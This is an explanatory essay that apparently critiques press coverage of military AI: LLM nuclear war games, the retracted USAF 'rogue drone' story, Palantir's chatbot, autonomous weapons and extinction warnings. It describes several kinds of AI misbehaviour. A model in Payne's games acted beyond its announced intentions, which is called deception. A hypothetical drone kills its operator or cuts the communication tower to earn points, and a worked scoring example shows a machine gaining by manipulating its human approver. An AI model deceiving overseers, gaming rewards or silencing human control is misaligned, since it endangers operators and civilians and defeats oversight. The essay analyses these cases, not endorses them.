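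Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of it comes from counting answers instead of games. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since Jensen and colleagues asked single questions in which the models faced no opponent fighting back and no loss of territory. Readers can infer little from their results about a long crisis, or from Payne's about an analyst who asks a chatbot one question. Neither study had human players for comparison.

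### Whether the models "decide" anything

Motherboard itself explained the nuclear strikes by saying that such models don't "think" or "decide" and are "merely advanced predictive engines". It compared the results to a "statistical slot machine".

This is partly right. Language models do work by prediction, and the reasons a model writes down may have little to do with what produced its choice. Rivera and colleagues gave the same warning in a note beneath the base model's justifications, but Motherboard ignored it a few paragraphs later when it wrote that the base model "gave troubling reasons" for its attacks.

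But prediction cannot explain the study's most important result. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base both work by predicting text, yet GPT-4 never launched a nuclear weapon, while the base model did so in about one action in fourteen. The difference came from GPT-4's further training. A general who knows only that a system predicts text therefore has almost no basis for judging which of the two it will resemble.

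The slot machine comparison is easier to test, because a slot machine would give unrelated answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched for 43 per cent of the crisis questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.46 and 0.78. That is much more consistent than a slot machine but too erratic for an adviser on nuclear weapons. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others.

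In Payne's games, the models' choices also changed with the situation in ways that chance cannot explain. Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went beyond them once the fighting became serious. Payne calls this deception. That interpretation relies partly on Claude's written reasoning, which may be no more trustworthy than the base model's, but whatever the cause, what Claude did still differed from what it had announced.

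In the practical sense, then, the models do decide. They take in a description of a crisis and select one option over others, and the selection depends on the details. A war game cannot show whether they understand or experience anything. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that people who are very certain about AI, especially about what it will never do, deserve scepticism. Motherboard's use of the word "merely" also warrants some scepticism.

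### The drone test that never happened

The other story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke about the advantages and dangers of autonomous weapons. He described training a drone in simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. He said the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator who refused it permission. After the trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

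The Society's staff published a summary of the conference, which Willison (2023) quoted on 1 June. It introduced the episode with the words "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" and gave no hint that the test might be imaginary. That evening Motherboard reported the anecdote in Vice's *AI Controlled Drone Goes Rogue Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. The first version stated as fact that the Air Force had conducted the test. Motherboard had asked two Air Force units for comment but published before either replied.

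Motherboard then updated the story three times. At 8:37 p.m. on 1 June, it put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no real person had died. At 12:55 a.m. on 2 June, it changed the story and headline because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. At 7:30 a.m., it changed them again after the Society sent a statement in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the drone was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

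Hamilton's original words, "we were training it in simulation", are hard to read as describing a thought experiment, and both he and the Air Force had reasons to play the story down. Still, nobody has produced evidence of a test. Hamilton said the Air Force did not need to run one to see that this was a "plausible outcome".

### The reward problem

The anecdote illustrates a real difficulty in training machines with points. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. An obedient drone earns 70 points. A drone that kills the operator and destroys every site earns 100. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan earns only 50, less than obedience. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does that instead and then destroys every site still earns 100. The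 designers have penalized one way of silencing the operator, but the drone can still earn more by silencing the operator than by obeying.

A better rule would give points only for approved targets. The drone would then gain nothing by cutting off its operator, but it might win more approvals by making doubtful targets look convincing. A person in the loop offers limited protection if the machine earns more by getting around or manipulating that person.

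An armed drone could attack its crew only if its AI system controlled its own actions, was able to hit the operator or the tower, and either discovered by trial and error that doing so helped it reach its goal or worked this out in advance. A program that only recognises missile sites in photographs cannot choose to bomb a tower. Motherboard linked the story to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that pursues paperclips regardless of the harm to everyone else. The comparison fits the story's logic but adds no evidence that the test took place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) has since provided better evidence of reckless behaviour in tests, from real models.

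### What a check would have caught

Motherboard needed an answer from Hamilton or the Air Force. Calling the Royal Aeronautical Society would not have been enough, because before Hamilton's retraction it was still describing the episode as a simulated test. The Air Force's denial arrived within hours of publication. The conference had ended a week earlier, so by waiting until the next morning Motherboard would have lost little except the chance to be early.

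The account itself also gave reason for doubt. Hamilton named no programme, date or type of drone. Anyone building such a simulation would have had to make it possible for the drone to destroy the operator and the tower, and a reporter could have asked who had done so and why. Without an answer, Motherboard could still have reported that a colonel had described such a test and that the Air Force had not confirmed it, which would have been accurate even after he withdrew the claim.

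The corrections were better than the original reporting. Motherboard dated and timed each one, rewrote the headline and opening paragraph, and kept Hamilton's first account beside his retraction so that readers could compare them. It also credited a rival, Insider, with the first denial. But the earliest update clarified that the death was simulated, which few readers needed to be told, and they could not tell from the quotation marks that the simulation itself was in doubt. The final version still called chatbot failures, including invented court cases, "instances of AI going rogue", though inventing a court case is a factual error and has little in common with attacking an operator to earn more points.

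By then the first version had spread widely. Channel 4 found that it had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, and that Insider and Fox News had run similar headlines. The defence site The War Zone published *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test*. Motherboard's new headline, reproduced in Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023), made clear that an official had misspoken, but the Instagram post that Lead Stories was checking still showed the old headline. Four days after the story broke, Tuquero (2023) addressed another Instagram post in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. A few weeks later, Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* judged that most people had ignored the correction.

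## Defence companies, armed drones and warnings of AI extinction

In April 2023 Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses, released a video of a chatbot helping to fight a war. The video promoted the company's new Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which lets customers run language models on their private networks. Gault described the video in *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, an article for Vice's Motherboard, and called the pitch "incredibly dangerous and weird".

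### Palantir's chatbot and the Russian tank

The video follows a "military operator" monitoring eastern Europe. AIP sends an alert that an enemy is gathering equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks the chatbot for details, then asks it to guess which units are there. At the operator's request, AIP sends a Reaper drone to take closer pictures, which show a Soviet-designed T-80 tank. The operator then asks for ways to attack it. AIP drafts three, using an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery or Javelin anti-tank missiles, and sends them up the chain of command. It also works out whether nearby troops have enough Javelins and automates the jamming of enemy communications.

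Gault's first objection was that the human in this loop does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve the answer. This is mostly fair, although he left out the photographs, which let the operator check the chatbot's guess. The operator had no such check on the three options. All three were attacks because the operator had asked only for those, and a commander who received the list would not have seen waiting as an option.

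His second objection was that language models make things up. The video showed AIP running general-purpose open models, such as FLAN-T5 XL and Dolly-v2-12b, rather than a model built for war. AIP's safeguards controlled what a model could access and do, and kept a secure record of every action. Those controls can stop a model from opening a secret file or launching a drone without permission, and the record would help investigators afterwards, but neither would catch a model that reported twelve Javelins where there were two. Gault concluded that Palantir was selling the Pentagon "the illusion of safety and control". That slightly overstates the problem, since access controls are useful for other reasons, but he was right that the video showed no safeguard against invented facts.

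Gault's article quotes the video but no reply from Palantir. The company did respond to a separate enquiry, and its response appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts*. A spokesperson cited the company's ethics policy, which treats AI as "a tool among other tools", and a blog post. The post accepts that firms whose products contribute to lethal force have a responsibility to confront the ethical problems. The passages the Centre quoted do not explain how AIP would detect a false statement.

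Much of the 2023 scenario is now ordinary military work. The US armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. *The Datafication of War* (Croft, 2025), a briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, also covers the use of Palantir's products in Ukraine and by Israel. The company earned nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, much of it from the Defense Department, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). With Democrats preparing to investigate its contracts, Palantir has begun to stress how its targeting software protects civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

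Better data can protect civilians, for instance by warning an officer that a target is next to a school. But faster software also lets an army attack more targets. If the software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong people but tripled the number of strikes, 50% more people would be hit by mistake.

### Autonomous weapons and the Red Cross

Laurent Gisel, a lawyer who leads work on warfare at the International Committee of the Red Cross, also worries about speed. He told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that armies now generate targets faster and attack them sooner, which leaves less room for human control. He said that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as soldiers usually are, and that some developers work far from any battlefield and may not realise this.

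Gisel wants governments to prohibit certain kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict others. He also wants specific limits on any AI system that takes the human out of the decision to kill. He thinks existing humanitarian law covers new weapons but needs additional rules for these.

Gault supported the interview with examples from two wars, and both need correcting. He wrote that the Israel Defense Forces had told journalists they did not thoroughly vet the lists produced by Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. This was not an official admission but the account of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The army itself said its analysts had to examine targets independently. The officers' account is still the best evidence for Gault's old complaint about Palantir,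 because it describes people whose approval had become a formality.

He also wrote that Russian drones in Ukraine "are deciding which humans to kill". Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, summarised the New York Times investigation behind this claim. On 6 July 2026 a drone guided entirely by AI flew at propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall before reaching them and exploded, killing three civilians. They may be the first civilians in that war known to have died in an attack by a fully AI-guided weapon. The drone had apparently targeted the tanks and killed the three people by accident. This may be a harder legal case than a deliberate killing, since neither a human nor a machine had chosen to kill them.

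Lavender gave officers names they could reject, while the Russian drone was an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. A rule requiring human approval for every attack would ban the drone but allow Lavender, even if the approval took only 20 seconds.

International rules are further off than Gault implied. He wrote that the UN had tried to pass a treaty in September 2026 and that American and Russian diplomats had stripped it of its power. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November. Experts have two years to write the rules, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding.

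Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Meridian, which will guide the development of future autonomous weapons. Gault noted that the project's leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, so he will be advising the Pentagon, an Anduril customer, on what to buy. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, criticised both initiatives for inviting conflicts of interest and lacking oversight.

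### The police drone manual in New Orleans

Gault described a smaller version of the same problem in 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. New Orleans police published a drone manual in February 2024 that banned weapons of any kind. In April 2026 a councilman asked whether any of the drones in the French Quarter were armed, and a police captain said no. On 24 June the council voted 4–3 to spend $250,000 on expanding the programme, which sends drones to some emergency calls ahead of officers.

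Around the time of the vote, the police website carried a revised manual that allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval. A local group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the change and began calling council members. By 1 July another version had replaced it and restored the ban. The department told Gault that the earlier text was a draft presented for review and that it would not arm its drones. It did not explain how or why the draft was published.

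The explanation is possible but a little odd, because the file name of the New Orleans Police Department's *sUAS (drones)* (2026) gives 21 June as its effective date. Even so, Gault overstated his evidence when he wrote that the department had "looked at ways to arm" its drones. The manual set out who could authorise a weapon, and he reported no purchase, test or design. Federal law also bans armed drones unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits them. His stronger finding is that the police told the council the new drones would not be armed, but around the time of the vote their website had a manual that allowed the superintendent to arm them.

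Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Gault that officers would find it easier to use force by pressing a button than by facing a person. He also pointed to a planned trial in Georgia of drones with "less lethal" weapons, meant to stop school shootings. The dispute in New Orleans has since shifted to surveillance. Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026) reports that the police published a map of drone flights at the end of August, while critics called for the program to be suspended. The superintendent called the opponents "a minority voice" and cited a survey in which most respondents supported the department's use of new technology.

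The drones come from Skydio, which promised in 2020 that "we will not put weapons on our drones". In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said he had got some of this wrong and that it was "not our place to tell [the armed forces] what they can and can't do". Anthropic took the opposite position and asked for contractual limits on the use of Claude in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic sued. A supplier's promise is weak protection, because Skydio dropped its own as its market grew and Anthropic was penalised for insisting on limits.

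### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

Motherboard published its best-known article about AI extinction in the spring of 2023, but it is unconfirmed whether Gault wrote it. The article covered an essay in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that an AI more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. Signatories of an open letter had just asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky replied that a pause was far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on the computing power anyone could use.

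Vice's headline was *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Motherboard added that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop. He had actually written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. He also wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

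The last phrase partly supports the headline, because Yudkowsky does think a nuclear war that some people would survive is better than an AI that leaves no survivors. But Motherboard added the threat to use nuclear weapons. Days later, Yudkowsky explained on Twitter that he had meant conventional strikes, and that he would have said so plainly if he had wanted anyone to use nuclear weapons first. In his proposal, the nuclear danger is that the country under attack might retaliate. Readers can find that reckless too, but it is a different proposal. Motherboard quoted the relevant sentences at length, so a careful reader could see the difference.

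Invented figures show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that enforcing a ban would add five percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, an expected loss of 250 million lives. Extinction would kill all eight billion or so, so the ban would have to cut the chance of extinction by about three percentage points to offset that loss. Yudkowsky believes extinction is almost certain without a ban, so for him a ban with a one in twenty chance of working would be worth the risk. Somebody who puts the danger at one in a thousand could not justify the ban even if it were certain to work.

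Motherboard's best argument was that the ban would not work. A strike by the United States or China on the other's data centres would start a war, and neither would give up a technology it considers vital because a rival asked. States have bombed nuclear facilities without causing a nuclear war, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed were for countries outside an agreement, so if both powers joined, the likely targets would be much weaker countries. He offered no convincing way to get both powers to join. Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book, was still arguing for a binding international freeze when he appeared on a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

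More broadly, the article argued that real dangers should come before imagined ones. Nuclear weapons exist, the world has seen what they do, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was "effectively dead". Motherboard was right about that treaty, New START, which expired in February 2026. The article also said AI was already doing harm. Police had jailed innocent Black people because of facial recognition errors, and scammers might soon use chatbots to manipulate victims.

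But a danger can be both hypothetical and serious. The atomic bomb was hypothetical in August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it, and governments that waited for proof would not have had it until the bombing of Hiroshima. People can also take more than one danger seriously. Two months after the article, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Political attention is limited, so the order in which dangers are addressed still matters, and one reason to put facial recognition errors first is that legislators know how to fix them. Motherboard's remarks about an old internet panic, in which Yudkowsky banned discussion of a thought experiment, were irrelevant to these questions.

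His airstrikes also sounded more outlandish in 2023 than they do now. In 2026 Gault published a 404 Media story headlined "Data Centers Are War Targets Now", about the danger of letting armed forces use commercial data centers.

### Is AI the next Manhattan Project?

Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons to argue for a ban, but the Trump administration makes the same comparison to argue for building faster. The president and the Energy Department have both spoken of "Manhattan Project 2.0". Gault distrusts the slogan. In his introduction to a March 2026 episode of Angry Planet on the subject, he asked whether the spread of language models was really as important as the atomic bomb, and whether AI needed its own version of the treaties and inspectors that restrain nuclear weapons.

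His guest, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had recently given his own answers in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The paper came out of a meeting funded by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter that Yudkowsky had thought too weak.

Panda thinks the comparison is most useful for thinking about people and organisations. Misperception, bad communication and poor incentives made the Cuban missile crisis dangerous, and an army could misuse a well-designed AI system for the same reasons. The United States vets everyone who handles nuclear weapons for reliability. Panda would extend that vetting to people who work with AI in sensitive military roles, partly because long use of chatbots has already changed some people's behaviour. He also points out that keeping a single secret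 could never have stopped the bomb from spreading, because the physics was widely understood, and that AI is similar in some ways.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is much less useful for controlling AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can account for both because they know roughly how much a bomb takes. Some people hope to regulate computer chips in the same way. Panda says nobody can name the amount of computing power that makes an AI dangerous, because the result also depends on the data, the training method and the design. States have also kept control of the material in weapons programmes, whereas private companies make and sell the chips.

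Panda warns that an AI breakthrough comparable to the atomic bomb might stay hidden for some time, unlike Hiroshima, which nobody could miss. Or there may be no such moment, only steady improvement as armies and businesses adopt the technology, as they did with electricity. Even the spread of nuclear weapons was hard to see. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, yet President Truman seems to have doubted for years afterwards that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

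Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Panda finds it hard to see what leading AI countries could offer other countries in a similar deal.

Several people at the meeting objected to the Manhattan Project slogan on the more practical ground that the American government doesn't build or own most of today's AI. In the 1940s it hired the scientists, owned the factories and kept the results secret. Companies are now spending more than $400 billion on data centres, against less than $50 billion for the original project. Their objection is a better argument against the slogan than Gault's question about importance, because even if AI turns out to matter more than the bomb, the slogan would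 still give officials a false idea of how much they control.

### Goats, parrots and word calculators

Gault's dislike of grand claims about AI also appears in his lighter work. *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is ‘Age of Empires II’* (Gault, 2026), published in June, describes how Adrian de Wynter, a Microsoft researcher, built part of a neural network out of goats in the strategy game. Each goat's position represents a 0 or a 1. De Wynter arranged the goats into a NAND gate, a switch that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital computer out of enough NAND gates. De Wynter also made a one-bit perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which sorts its input into one of two classes.

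De Wynter argued that people see human traits in a chatbot because it talks to them, and stop seeing those traits when goats do the same kind of calculation. He reviewed several hundred computer science papers and found that more than half started from the assumption that language models have such traits.

Gault wrote that de Wynter had built a language model in the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Age of Empires II's goats used as AI building blocks* made clear that he had not. De Wynter's paper takes no position on whether language models have human attributes. The goats are a good warning against judging by conversation, but a poor argument against machine consciousness. If a computer could simulate a human brain, enough goats could in principle do so too, and nobody would conclude that people are unconscious. Gault also suggested that readers reconsider whether Claude has a "constitution",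 but the constitution is simply a document Anthropic wrote and uses in training.

Whether an AI system is conscious does not affect how dangerous it is as a weapon. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia did not need to be conscious to do so. A system's abilities and how often it makes mistakes matter much more, and Gault's best-known labels for AI do not separate the two. In 2023 Motherboard called the most advanced AIs "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues for systems that string together likely words without understanding them. Gault used his own term, "word calculators", in 2025.

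Both are now poor descriptions of what AI can do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Nobody had published a solution before, so the AI could not have been repeating one. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. They proved that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The proof is correct and has been checked by computer, though a mathematician disputes how much of the credit belongs to OpenAI.

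The proof is much weaker evidence of reliability in war, because failed attempts are acceptable in mathematics. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a checker can recognise the success. Ten thousand attempts would then almost certainly produce at least one success, and the failures would waste only time and electricity. An officer who asks whether a ship is carrying weapons parts has no such checker and may act on the first answer. A system that was right 99 per cent of the time would still misidentify about ten targets in every thousand.

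Recent tests suggest that models can misjudge a situation when information is missing. *Age of LLM* (2026) tested 15 models in 54 matches of a strategy game that hid part of the map. About 58 per cent of their illegal moves came from errors about the state of the game, including what the map concealed. There were too few matches for the ranking of the models to mean much, but the errors are relevant to armies, which face hidden information all the time. People at the nuclear meeting described current models as "spiky", meaning excellent at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a good result in one field is weak evidence about another.

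Calling a language model a "word calculator" overstates its reliability. An army would be unwise to trust one the way an accountant can trust a pocket calculator, without checking every answer.
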